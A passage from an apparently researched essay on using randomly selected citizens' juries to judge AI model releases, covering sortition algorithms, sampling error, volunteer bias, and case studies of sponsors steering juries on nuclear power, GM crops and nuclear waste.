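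People who decline a jury invitation because the dates clash probably do so for reasons that have little to do with their opinions, unlike those who believe the consultation is a sham. If an AI company invited people to a jury on its own model, those most suspicious of the company might well be the most likely to decline. Paying jurors would help a parent or a shopkeeper attend, but would do little to persuade someone who thinks the company has already decided. Jacquet chose his interviewees for variety, so we cannot use his interviews to estimate how common each reason is among the public.

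### Quotas and unequal chances

Organisers correct for untypical volunteers by setting quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. To meet these quotas, they have to give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others.

Suppose half the adults in a town are graduates, but 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a jury. A jury of 20 drawn at random from these volunteers would have about 16 graduates. If the organiser requires ten from each group, each graduate has a 10 in 80 chance of a seat (12.5%) and each non-graduate has a 10 in 20 chance (50%). *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that nobody can correct a skewed pool and keep the chances exactly equal. Unequal chances also tempt people to lie, since a graduate in this town could nearly quadruple his chance by claiming to have no degree.

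Quotas on six or seven traits are much harder to satisfy, and many different lotteries might satisfy them. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods. The older one, LEGACY, fills the seats one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seem unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. It usually finds a valid panel eventually, but it doesn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. A method that gave the same ten graduates a seat every time would also satisfy the town's quotas.

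Their own method, leximin, designs the whole lottery before drawing anyone. It assigns probabilities to a set of valid panels so that the lowest chance any volunteer has of a seat is as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one that raises the second-lowest chance the most, and so on. In the town, no lottery can give every volunteer more than a 12.5% chance, and leximin reaches that limit by giving all 80 graduates an equal chance.

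Real cases have too many valid panels for a computer to list. Leximin therefore starts with a few panels, finds the fairest lottery among them, and adds the panel that would improve fairness most. It repeats the last two steps until no new panel would help, then draws one panel from the final lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues tested both methods, LEGACY and leximin, on data from ten real panels in Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of a seat. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The lowest chance for any volunteer in that pool was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and was 2.6% under leximin. Across all ten panels, the lowest chance under leximin ranged from 26% to 65% of the average. The volunteers with almost no chance under LEGACY tended to have several overrepresented traits. The Sortition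 Foundation, which recruited Climate Assembly UK, had used leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines picked the winning panel's three digits live. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could check that her chance was 4.7%. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia found that such lotteries also work well on other real pools. A jury on an AI release should be drawn this way, because it would reassure people that the company had not picked the winning panel.

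Leximin makes the chances of selection as equal as possible among volunteers, but it cannot correct for people who never replied. A post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot makes this criticism of the Nature paper and describes quotas as only "supposedly" compensating for an unrepresentative pool.

### How much 20 people can tell us

Sampling error would remain even if nobody refused. If a share *p* of the public holds an opinion, the share in a random sample of *n* people will be within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of it about 95% of the time. For a question that splits the public 50/50, the margins are:

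| Members | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points |
| 40 | 15.5 points |
| 150 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members, according to Spada and Peixoto. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who proposed a "minipopulus" of randomly chosen citizens, suggested about 1,000.

The 14 to 6 vote is therefore compatible with between about 50% and 90% of the public agreeing. If 60% of the public opposed a release, a random jury of 20 would still have a majority in favour about 13% of the time and would split evenly about 12% of the time. Quotas on traits that correlate with opinions can narrow these margins a little.

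Strictly, the formula applies only to the opinions jurors arrive with. Jurors influence each other once they start talking, so their final votes are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Spada and Peixoto compare a panel to one group in a medical trial that treats whole groups at a time. Averaging out one group's quirks would take several independent panels. The two know of no design that combines several panels in this way, although Peter Dienel's planning cells came close.

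### Who volunteers for a jury on AI

Refusals can distort a jury in a way that adding seats does not correct. In a hypothetical public, 40% of people trust AI companies. An organiser sends out 10,000 invitations, and 6% of the people who trust the companies accept, compared with 3% of everyone else.

| | Trust AI companies | Do not trust them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
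| Volunteers | 240 | 180 | 420 |
| Share of volunteers | 57% | 43% | 100% |

A group that is a minority of the public is a majority of the volunteers. The overall acceptance rate is 4.2%, close to the OECD median, so the organiser would have no reason to suspect a bias. A panel of 150 would be worse than one of 20 in one respect, because the group's share of the panel would more reliably be close to the wrong figure of 57%. The bias could also run the other way, if people who fear AI were keener to attend.

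Quotas on age and sex may not help. If men and women are equally likely to trust the companies, choosing ten of each leaves the jury 57% trusting. The result changes little even if the sexes clearly differ. Suppose 50% of men and 30% of women trust the companies. The volunteers would then be 225 men, 67% of them trusting, and 195 women, 46% trusting. A jury with equal numbers of men and women would still be 56% trusting.

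A quota on trust itself would solve the problem. The organiser would pick 8 of the 240 trusting volunteers and 12 of the 180 others, giving the second group twice the chance of a seat. This would exactly offset their lower rate of volunteering, so everyone who was sent a letter would have the same 0.2% chance of a seat.

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, turn this idea into a general method. The organiser should select each person from the pool with a probability proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is that person's probability of accepting an invitation. Nobody can observe *q*, so Flanigan and colleagues estimate it by comparing the volunteers' traits with survey data on the whole population. An organiser who never asked about trust in AI companies could correct for it only through traits that correlate with it.

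The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting. Jacquet's 64-year-old, who thinks consultation is a pretence, may have a *q* near zero, in which case no weighting can get him onto the jury. The distrustful people who do volunteer may be milder than those who don't.

### What an 80% rule can fix

Many organisers include a recommendation only if about 80% of members say they can live with it, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė call a common rule of thumb. Some defenders of small panels also use this threshold to answer worries about bias. If 80% of a panel agrees, the panel could overstate public support by almost 30 points and a majority of the public would still agree. In the invented jury above, a proposal that appealed only to people who trust AI companies would get 57% and fail.

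The rule works as long as the missing people would have changed only the vote count, but they might also have changed other jurors' minds. Spada and Peixoto imagine a panel that overwhelmingly prefers option A because nobody in the room could make the best argument for option B. An AI jury with no translators or illustrators might be unanimous for the same reason.

A supermajority rule also favours the default outcome, which for an AI model depends on how the organiser writes the rule. If jurors need 80% to recommend a delay, the company launches whenever they fall short. Suppose 60% of the public wanted a delay. A random jury of 20 would have the 16 votes needed only about 5% of the time, unless discussion changed people's minds. If approval needed 80% instead, five jurors could stop the jury from endorsing a useful model. Spada and Peixoto suspect that high thresholds make recommendations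 more timid, though they admit that no case studies show this. Publishing the full vote would at least let readers apply their own threshold.

### Do panels think like the public?

Climate Assembly UK shows that a panel can match the public's opinions if its organisers measure them. Everyone who replied answered a question that the pollster Ipsos MORI had put to the public in July 2019, about how concerned they were about climate change. The organisers treated the answer as one of their seven criteria:

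| Concern about climate change | UK public | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 52% | 49% |
| Fairly concerned | 33% | 32% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 15% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 3% |

The organisers included slightly too many people from the bottom two groups combined, in case some dropped out. *Evaluation of CAUK* also concluded that members' views on climate change were broadly representative before the assembly began. Members may still have differed from the public in ways nobody measured, such as patience with long meetings.

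Most organisers balance only demographic traits. France's climate convention did so, according to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė. Studies reviewed by Jacquet found that panel members are more often male than the public, and tend to be older, better educated, more interested in politics and more confident in their own political influence. But these gaps were much smaller than in most other political activities.

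Some proposals for AI panels assume that a panel matching the public's demographics will also match its opinions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting assemblies decide whether companies may train generative AI on people's data. It describes demographic similarity as "ensuring" that an assembly reflects the perspectives of the wider community.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and used leximin to draw 250 panels of 40 people for each set of quotas. They measured how far each panel's climate concern differed from the pool's. The last column below converts the average differences into the number of panel members who would have to be replaced to match the pool.

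| Quotas | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas made no difference, and adding party barely helped, even though party and climate concern are moderately related in Britain. Only a quota on climate concern itself reduced the error much. The test was easier than real recruitment because Kalayci and colleagues compared each panel with the pool it came from. A real panel would also reflect any difference between the volunteers and the public. The test covers only one topic in one country. Opinions on AI might follow age or education more closely, but an organiser would have to show that before relying on it.

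### Should organisers stop claiming to represent the public?

Spada and Peixoto argue that small samples, group effects, refusals and gaps in the lists from which organisers draw names can make a jury less representative. Electoral registers, for example, may omit immigrants and homeless people. Spada and Peixoto regard themselves as practitioners and advocates of mini-publics, and they developed their article from a blog post through discussions with scholars and other practitioners, according to DemocracySpot's *New publication* (2025).

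Quotas cannot cover every combination of traits. A jury of 20 can have the right number of women and the right number of young people without having any young women. If age, income, education and region each have five categories, and sex has two, including one person from every combination would take 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 people.

Spada and Peixoto think it is too optimistic to expect permanent, well-funded panels to attract more volunteers. Those who expect this say people refuse because most panels have been unpaid one-off events with little influence. But in the OECD's data, acceptance rates were 3% for an assembly in Belgium and 7.5% and 10% for two in Ireland, both countries with a lot of experience. The rates were 44% in Georgia and 17.5% in the Italian city of Bologna, both of which had practically no experience. Compulsory service might not make panels representative either, since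 American court juries still overrepresent people who are white, older and better educated.

Other defenders, including the political scientist James Fishkin, say that a mini-public is meant to show what people would think if they were well informed, so its verdict ought to differ from poll results. This is a good reply to the complaint that jurors change their minds. But jurors still need to start with roughly the public's range of views, or their verdict shows only what an unusual group thinks once it is well informed.

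Defenders also argue that a jury is more inclusive than a public meeting full of the usual activists. Spada and Peixoto agree that panels are more diverse, but suspect that larger recruitment budgets explain much of the difference. They found only one study comparing random and open invitations to otherwise similar events, and it showed little difference in inclusiveness. Almost any jury would resemble the public more than an AI company's executives do, but the company still could not honestly say that the public had approved its model.

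A company that advertises its jury as representative of the nation could also lose much of the legitimacy it gained if a journalist finds that the membership is skewed. In Germann's survey experiment with 1,308 people, involving a mini-public made a decision-making process seem considerably more legitimate, but even minor biases in the panel's membership substantially reduced that gain, and larger ones eliminated it.

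Spada and Peixoto prefer to justify lotteries on the grounds that organised groups find them hard to capture. The Obama White House once invited people to submit questions online and vote on them. More than 92,000 people posted questions. After a campaign group mobilised its supporters, seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana. An open vote on an AI release would be just as easy to flood. A lottery would be harder to flood, even if few people accepted the invitation.

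### Who speaks once the jury meets

A quota can give non-graduates half the seats on a jury without giving them half the influence. If 20 jurors share an hour equally, each has three minutes to speak, but if four confident members talk for half the hour, the other 16 have less than two minutes each.

Ballangé (2025), in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, studied the panels that the European Union convened in 2021 and 2022 for its Conference on the Future of Europe. She argues that moving panels to a regional or transnational scale often worsens inequalities of education, gender and social background, especially when the subject is complex or unfamiliar. Some members exclude themselves because they feel they have nothing competent to say. The same feeling led some of Jacquet's interviewees to decline their invitations, so people who overcome it when they accept may still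 give in to it later.

Most jurors considering an AI release will be unfamiliar with AI testing, so one who writes software for a living could easily become the group's unofficial expert, even if he knew nothing about biological weapons. If people at ease with technology also trust AI companies more, the discussion could favour the companies even when the jury has the right number of sceptics.

Good facilitation can reduce the problem. Climate Assembly UK had a professional facilitator at every table and drew up new seating plans each day, mixing the tables by its seven recruitment criteria. It also paid members £150 a weekend and had a staffed quiet room. An AI jury could add a secret ballot and publish how the vote split by education and by initial trust in the companies. Readers could then see, for example, whether every non-graduate started out doubtful and ended up agreeing with the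 software developer.

### What an AI jury should mirror

How closely a jury needs to resemble the public depends on its job. A jury that sets a capability threshold is supposed to tell a regulator how much danger people would accept if they understood the issue. Its answer is evidence about the public only if its members started with roughly the public's range of opinions.

A jury that reviews whether a developer broke its own safety framework is more like a trial jury. Trial jurors need to have no stake in the result and to be different enough to notice one another's mistakes, but nobody checks whether their opinions match the public's. Advice on a single release involves both kinds of question, so it needs impartial jurors whose opinions also resemble the public's.

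People outside the jury seem to care more about shared opinions than shared demographics. Kalayci and colleagues asked their respondents, and another 576 people in a second survey, which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, party mattered most by a wide margin. For a climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when party was not shown, and came second when it was. Respondents aged 16 to 29 also cared a lot about age. When asked for other useful traits, people most often suggested listening, openness and taking part constructively, which are hard to set quotas for.

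People may also prefer a jury that doesn't exactly match the population. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports that, in a survey of about 3,000 people in the UK, respondents had more trust in climate assemblies that gave a bigger say to those most affected. A jury on AI might therefore give extra seats to people whose jobs are at risk, or to patients who hope a model will find them a treatment. Extra seats would suit a jury looking for overlooked harms, but they would skew the results of one estimating how much risk the whole public accepts.

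A jury setting a threshold should start with the four standard quotas: age, sex, region, and income or education. It should add one on attitudes to AI, such as trust in the companies or concern about the speed of development, and probably one on party, if views on AI divide along party lines. More than that would be hard to manage with 20 seats, because every extra quota tends to make volunteers' chances of selection less equal, and a group that makes up 5% of the public is entitled to only one seat.

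The attitude question should copy the wording of a recent national poll, as Climate Assembly UK's did, so that the organiser has a target to match. Volunteers should answer it when they reply, before they read any briefing. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that balancing opinions can look like an attempt to fix the result. A sponsor could also choose a question that suited its interests. An oversight panel could prevent this by selecting the question and publishing the targets before the invitation letters go out.

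Climate Assembly UK barred elected politicians, their staff and employees of political parties from taking part. A jury on an AI release should similarly bar anyone who works for the developer, its competitors or a group campaigning on the release, and anyone who owns a large stake in the developer.

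## Whether a sponsor can steer a jury

Even a perfectly selected jury answers a question and reads a briefing that other people wrote. Nelkin showed governments trying to use public participation for their own ends, but none of the nuclear exercises she studied was a jury. Later panels on nuclear power, farm biotechnology and nuclear waste were more like juries. Their sponsors or organisers usually favoured a particular answer, and some got it, but South Australia's panel flatly rejected the government's nuclear waste proposal.

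### Britain asks again about nuclear power

In July 2006 the British government concluded that nuclear power had a role in the country's future energy supply. Greenpeace challenged the decision in court, and in February 2007 a High Court judge ruled it unlawful because the consultation behind it had been "manifestly inadequate and unfair". The government had to consult again. In its new consultation document, published in May, it already stated a preliminary view that energy companies should have the option of building new nuclear stations.

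The sponsor was the Department of Trade and Industry (renamed the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform during the project). It hired the research firm Opinion Leader to hold one-day events in nine cities on 8 September 2007. According to Participedia, the aim was an informed debate among a demographically representative sample of citizens. Opinion Leader recruited the participants, provided the facilitators, and drafted the handouts and slides. It also worked on short films with the department and others. Participants got most of their information from this material. The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007) quotes a nuclear expert at Friends of the Earth, who complained that "we were never able to put our side of the case across".

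The main question began "In the context of tackling climate change and ensuring energy security" and asked whether giving companies the option to build nuclear power stations would be in the public interest. *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News) reported that 44% of the 949 people polled thought it would. In early results, 89% were concerned about safety and 92% about new waste. *Problems with the nuclear consultation* (openDemocracy, 2007) pointed out that earlier research had led the government to expect more support for nuclear power when people considered it as a response to climate change. The question's opening words might therefore have gained the government a few percentage points.

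Greenpeace (2007) complained to the market research industry's standards board. It objected that participants had to say whether they agreed that nuclear stations could make "an important contribution" to cutting emissions, but on waste had to say how satisfied they were with the government's plans. The printed material coloured nuclear power and renewables green, and coal, oil and gas blue. A participant in Newcastle said one film had set the opposing views to "doom ridden music" and the government's view to something calmer. The organisers refused Greenpeace's request to see the film. Greenpeace's evidence against the facilitators was weaker, because it came from a different set of meetings in July.

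The Market Research Standards Board set out how the briefing was produced in its October 2008 ruling. A citizens' advisory board and a rehearsal with 30 members of the public checked whether people could follow the drafts. Stakeholders, including environmental groups and the nuclear industry, got the drafts three days before a workshop and had four days afterwards to send written comments. They later had five days to comment on a revised version. Those last comments went to the department, which decided how to respond and prepared the final wording. Opinion Leader approved the changes without having seen all the comments, and the stakeholders never saw the final text. Opinion Leader kept no record of who had changed what, or why, and did not review the finished material as a whole.

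The board found several examples of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information, which created a "material risk" of leading people towards a particular answer. It said the breach was neither minor nor trivial, but only notified the firm formally and told it to correct its process. Viki Cooke of Opinion Leader replied that the board was "not competent to assess" such methods, according to Research Live's *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods* (2008). The government said the ruling "does not undermine our decision", since the events were one part of a much larger consultation. It also noted that the board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*.

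Nobody reran the events with a corrected briefing, so we can't tell how many of the 44% were persuaded by the original one. But the ruling shows that a briefing can become biased without anyone planning it. Officials who already believed in the policy made one edit after another in response to comments from people who didn't, and no one outside the department checked the combined effect.

### Farm biotechnology

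*Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) compares five exercises on genetically modified (GM) crops and related technology. Three were consensus conferences, a Danish design in which a small lay panel questions experts and writes a report.

| Exercise | Sponsor or organiser | Participants | How the design limited critics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987 | Danish Board of Technology | Lay panel | Very little; critics also had public money for their own campaigns | Parliament excluded animals from a gene technology research programme |
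| Germany, 1991–92 | Research ministry; Berlin Science Centre | About 50 experts, campaigners and officials | No comparison with other ways of controlling weeds | Environmental groups walked out |
| UK, 1994 | A public research council; Science Museum | Lay panel | No minority views in the report | Organisers announced "qualified support" |
| France, 1998 | Government; a parliamentary office | Lay panel | All the chosen experts were scientists | The office changed a recommendation in its own advice |
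| UK, 2003 | Government | Over 20,000 people at open meetings, plus selected focus groups | Focus groups got claims without their sources | Open meetings were mostly sceptical |

The German exercise is the clearest example of a sponsor getting its way through the choice of question, although it was not a lay panel. The research ministry was promoting biotechnology, and the subject was crops engineered to survive weedkiller. Environmental groups wanted to compare these crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused and asked only what the crops themselves might do. Critics therefore had to prove a particular risk to have grounds for a ban, while supporters did not need to prove a benefit. The groups also had to comment on long expert reports in their own time, and one of their experts said he had not imagined "you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top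 of people".

In Britain in 1994, two members of the steering committee tried and failed to keep "extreme" opponents off the list of experts. The organisers then told the panel to write a single report. Panel members had worried about who controlled the technology, but their report mostly reduced this concern to safety rules and patents. Even so, the panel opposed any extension of patent rights and wanted compulsory labels on GM food, neither of which was government policy. The organisers presented the report as support for the technology, while a campaign group published extracts from it as criticism.

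The French sponsor exerted some of its influence after the verdict. The panel wanted a citizens' commission inside the government's scientific advisory committee, but the parliamentary office that had organised the conference recommended keeping the two separate. The office's president then announced his own positions, having taken the panel's views "into account". The official advice left out what the panel had asked for.

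Levidow is a critic of these exercises and relied on other people's accounts for most of them. He tends to treat a panel's interest in safety rules as a sign that the organisers had diverted the panel, although its members may have cared about safety. But the German organisers themselves said their exercise took the technology's development as its starting point, so that part of his case doesn't depend on his interpretation.

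Denmark seems to have done better because critics had their own resources. Parliament had set aside money for environmental groups and trade unions to stimulate debate. NOAH, the Danish branch of Friends of the Earth, held ten public conferences on subjects such as organic farming and seed diversity. By the time the lay panel met, the public had already heard the case against the technology. But the panel also had a sympathetic audience in parliament, where a "green" majority had banned most releases of GM organisms the year before.

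### A jury of smallholders

Critics of a technology can steer a jury too. In 2001 five organisations held a modified citizens' jury called Prajateerpu ("people's verdict" in Telugu) in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The organisers included the University of Hyderabad, two British research institutes and the Andhra Pradesh Coalition in Defence of Diversity (Pimbert and Wakeford, *Prajateerpu*, 2002). The jurors had to compare three scenarios for the future of farming in the state and judge Vision 2020, the state government's modernisation plan, whose foreign backers included the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID).

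The 19 jurors were smallholders, mostly Dalits (members of the lowest castes) or indigenous people, and most were women. The organisers did not try to mirror the state's population. According to Wakeford and Singh's *The people's vision*, the jurors questioned 13 witnesses over four days, including biotechnology companies, state officials and development experts. The jurors concluded that GM crops would do little to reduce malnutrition. They also rejected mechanisation, contract farming and the merging of small farms, and asked for self-reliance and community control over resources.

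The report caused what *Participatory Processes for Policy Change* calls a "storm of controversy", in which critics accused the jury of bias against industrial farming. The head of DFID's India office published a reply to the report's criticisms of his department. The advance publicity gave the accusation of bias some support. The day before the hearings, GMWatch's campaign dispatch *Indian Farmers Vs Globalised Capital* announced that farmers were about to put the plans of the World Bank and DFID "on trial".

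The witness list looks reasonably balanced, so the complaint is strongest on how the jurors were selected. The 19 smallholders were unlikely to support a plan that would merge small farms and replace farm labour with machines. Their verdict is good evidence of what the people with most to lose, who had little say in Vision 2020, thought after hearing both sides, but poor evidence of what the public of Andhra Pradesh would have concluded. A campaign against an AI model could get an equally predictable verdict by choosing a jury of illustrators.

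### South Australia says no

The best evidence against the capture claim is from South Australia, where in 2016 a royal commission recommended that the state consider building a dump for other countries' high-level nuclear waste, which could earn it billions of dollars. Premier Jay Weatherill's government was interested and paid for two citizens' juries as part of a six-month consultation. The newDemocracy Foundation, a non-profit, designed the juries, and the company democracyCo ran them.

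The first jury, of about 50 people, read the commission's report in July and chose what the whole state should discuss. The second met in Adelaide for six days over three weekends to say under what circumstances, "if any", South Australia could take foreign nuclear waste. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) puts the number who took part at 328, though the jury is usually described as having 350 members. Carson was newDemocracy's research director, so she was reviewing her own organisation's work, but she is frank about its failures.

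Organisers drew the jurors at random to match the state's demographic profile, without a quota on attitudes to nuclear waste. Carson estimates that about 5% arrived with strong views, roughly what she would expect among the public. newDemocracy wrote the jurors' workbook with Ned Crosby's Jefferson Center. But the jurors had also seen leaflets from the government agency running the wider consultation, and much of this material promoted the dump. Jurors showed it to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. Carson says the leaflets made that suspicion plausible and undermined the premier's assurances to the contrary.

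The jurors helped choose the witnesses. A reference group that included the state's Conservation Council and the business lobby Business SA advised on candidates, and each juror got five red stickers to vote with. democracyCo then added three witnesses the jurors had not chosen. InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) quotes juror Brett Aylen, an architect, as saying he felt "a little bit manipulated". democracyCo's chief executive replied that the jurors had asked about financial modelling and the health effects of radiation but had not picked anyone who could explain them.

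Supporters of the dump were unhappy as well. Heard (2016), in *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list*, complained that every economist who appeared before the jury had opposed the proposal. The political scientist Haydon Manning, who had appeared as an expert witness, called the process chaotic and biased. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the witness list was fair, but they suggest that the sponsor didn't control it, since a government that wanted a yes is unlikely to have chosen only economists who opposed the dump.

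About two-thirds of the jurors rejected the dump under any circumstances, and a minority would have considered it under certain conditions. Weatherill told the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016) debate that the jurors did not trust the economic modelling or the government's ability to build and run such a facility. He said they also gave great weight to the opposition of Aboriginal South Australians, whose past experience of the nuclear industry had left them deeply distrustful.

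A survey of 4,000 South Australians during the same consultation found 43% in favour of pursuing a waste facility and 37% opposed. A random sample of 328 would normally fall within about five points of that 37%. Even if everyone who took neither side had become an opponent, opposition would have reached only 57%. So either some supporters changed their minds or the jury was unrepresentative from the start. The survey question was also milder, since people can favour pursuing an idea and still reject the only version offered.

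Some of the shift may have come from pressure inside the jury. In the later sessions, a group of jurors stuck red dots on their name tags to mean "no". Carson compares this to wearing a "GUILTY" badge on a criminal jury, and her organisation recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. The consultation's official advisory board also heard that some jurors had pressured others during the writing of a minority report, according to InDaily's *Insiders’ critique of “problematic” nuclear jury* (2016). About 30 such comments in a jury of 328 is a serious failure of facilitation. Intimidation alone could hardly account for a two-to-one majority, though some intimidated jurors probably kept quiet.

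Weatherill told parliament on 15 November that the government would make no change to law or policy "at this time". The opposition Liberal Party had withdrawn its support for the idea the week before. He proposed a referendum if both main parties came to support the dump, with a veto for the local Aboriginal community, and cited the survey as a reason to keep discussing it. In June 2017 he declared the idea "dead", as The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017) reported, which counts against the cynical reading that he had been looking for a more favourable answer than the jury's.

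Iain Walker of newDemocracy said that everyone who had accused the organisers of "manufacturing consent" should now eat their words. He was right about this jury, but the South Australian government was a clumsy sponsor, and the jurors had a lot to help them resist it: a published royal commission report, experts who did not need the government's data, months of news coverage and an organised opposition. Better leaflets might have helped the government, but a sponsor that kept the main facts to itself would have had a far greater advantage.

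### What experiments add

In real cases it is hard to separate a sponsor's influence from other influences, so some researchers have tried to isolate it. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), gave people one of two articles about campaign finance reform. One presented limits on donations as a threat to free speech, and the other as a check on special interests. Which article people read affected their opinions. Some readers then discussed the subject in small groups. The effect persisted in groups where everyone had read the same article but disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both. Among people who had no discussion, the effect had faded about ten days later.

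This is encouraging for juries that hear both sides, but jurors normally all read the same information pack. If the pack is slanted, their discussions will resemble those of the groups in which everyone had read the same article, and only a witness or a well-informed juror can supply the other view. The 2007 nuclear events look vulnerable on this evidence because everyone received the same handouts and voted the same day, before any effect could fade.

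Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury about a road through rainforest in Queensland, measuring jurors' opinions at several stages. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) they report that jurors changed their minds mostly while taking in information, and much less during the formal discussion afterwards. One small jury can't establish a general rule. If the pattern is common, though, an organiser who keeps the discussion fair but neglects the briefing has overlooked the stage that influences jurors more.

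The order of witnesses can matter too, but no position is always best. In a 1959 experiment by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, people judged a lawsuit after getting both sides. The second side had the advantage when it came a week after the first and people judged the case right away. The first side had the advantage when people got both sides together and judged the case a week later. A jury that heard a developer's critics on the first weekend and its chief scientist on the last morning would be close to the first arrangement, which favored the side heard last. Calling both back for a short final session would be an easy fix.

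The best experimental evidence on facilitators comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state that expected to become rich from oil. In 2004 it held public meetings across the country on how to use the money. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu assigned the discussion leaders at random and found that a group's conclusions depended significantly on its leader. Because the assignment was random, differences between villages are unlikely to explain the result. Professional facilitators under observation might have less influence than the leaders of these community meetings did.

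None of these experiments tested what happens when a sponsor withholds facts. Druckman and Nelson's readers saw different emphases on a public controversy and could find more information elsewhere. If an AI developer runs ten safety tests on an unreleased model and gives the jury only eight, a critic and a supporter can debate those results for two days without mentioning the other two, because neither has seen them. The jurors will have been misled even though they heard opposing witnesses, the condition that removed the framing effect.

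Adding jurors would not correct the error either. If 21 jurors each have a 60% chance of judging a model correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. But jurors who have all missed the same failed test make the same mistake, so a majority vote can't cancel it out. Before-and-after surveys would not detect the problem, because they measure how much opinions changed, not whether the jurors had the information they needed.

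### Which choices matter most

The evidence is too uneven to measure the effects of a sponsor's five choices on a common scale, but it supports a rough order:

1. **The question.** In Germany it excluded the alternative that critics most wanted to discuss, and no amount of good argument inside the exercise could bring it back. In South Australia the words "if any" allowed the jurors to refuse.
2. **The briefing and witnesses.** The British ruling is the only formal finding against an organiser in these cases, and the Queensland jury suggests that information moves opinions more than discussion does. South Australia's leaflets show that a crude attempt can backfire. This choice would move to first place where the sponsor holds all the data, as an AI developer would.
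3. **The selection.** Prajateerpu shows how far a hand-picked jury can go towards settling the verdict in advance. It ranks third only because a lottery with an independent organiser removes most of the sponsor's control.
4. **The facilitation.** The experiment in São Tomé found a real effect, but there is little evidence of sponsors using facilitators to get a particular verdict. In South Australia the facilitators' failure was that they could not restrain a faction that opposed the sponsor's idea.
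5. **The response.** It comes too late to change the verdict, although the French parliamentary office changed what readers of its advice heard about one. It matters far more to whether a jury has any effect on policy.

### Safeguards that would have worked

Both Britain and South Australia had something like an oversight panel. The British stakeholders could comment, but the department decided what to do with their comments. South Australia's advisory board was responsible for making sure the juries were fair. Its five members knew about criminal juries and medical and market research but had no experience of deliberative panels, Carson says, and they first met newDemocracy on the morning the first jury began. The board did not help choose the method or the firms, and its sharpest criticisms appeared after the verdict.

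A useful panel would start work before anyone had drafted the question and would have to approve the final text. It should include at least one committed critic and one committed supporter of whatever the jury is judging. Requiring unanimity would give each member a veto and could delay the jury indefinitely. A simple alternative is to let any member who objects to a passage add a short reply beside it, so that jurors see the disagreement.

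Letting jurors call witnesses reduces the sponsor's control, but jurors can only ask for people they have heard of. They may also choose by reputation or, like the South Australian jurors, leave out a subject they want explained. democracyCo's three additions were defensible, but it was a mistake to let them surprise the jurors. Organisers could announce at the start that jurors will choose, say, ten witnesses, that each side will nominate two more, and that the oversight panel will fill any gaps and publish its reasons.

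Jurors also need a way to change a bad question. South Australia's first jury is a good model because it helped set the agenda before the second jury met. A simpler method is to let a jury amend its question by majority vote on the first day and to guarantee space in the report for dissent. The British panel of 1994 had no space for dissent in its report, which made it easier for the organisers to present a divided group as broadly supportive.

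Paying for independent expertise does the most to correct an imbalance of knowledge. The Danish grants let critics develop a case before the lay panel met, whereas the German groups had to respond to expert reports without pay. An independent expert paid to examine an AI release would also need the full list of tests the developer had run, including abandoned ones.

Publishing the material lets outsiders find errors, as Greenpeace did with the British handouts and slides. But the ruling on its complaint came 13 months after the events, too late to affect the participants or the policy. Organisers should publish the material at least a few weeks before the hearings, along with a log of every change, who asked for it and why. The standards board thought Opinion Leader should have kept such a log. Where security prevents publication, the jury's independent expert should still receive the log.

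A design that Carson suggested to improve discussion would also make steering easier to detect. In hindsight, she thinks newDemocracy should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, each with its own witnesses, and brought them together only at the end. To test the effect of the briefing, an organiser could give some juries a pack written by the sponsor and others a pack written by its critics, then publish all the verdicts before bringing the juries together. Similar verdicts would be good evidence that neither pack had determined the outcome, provided that the sponsor and the critics had seen the same test results.

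## Whether decision-makers act on what juries say

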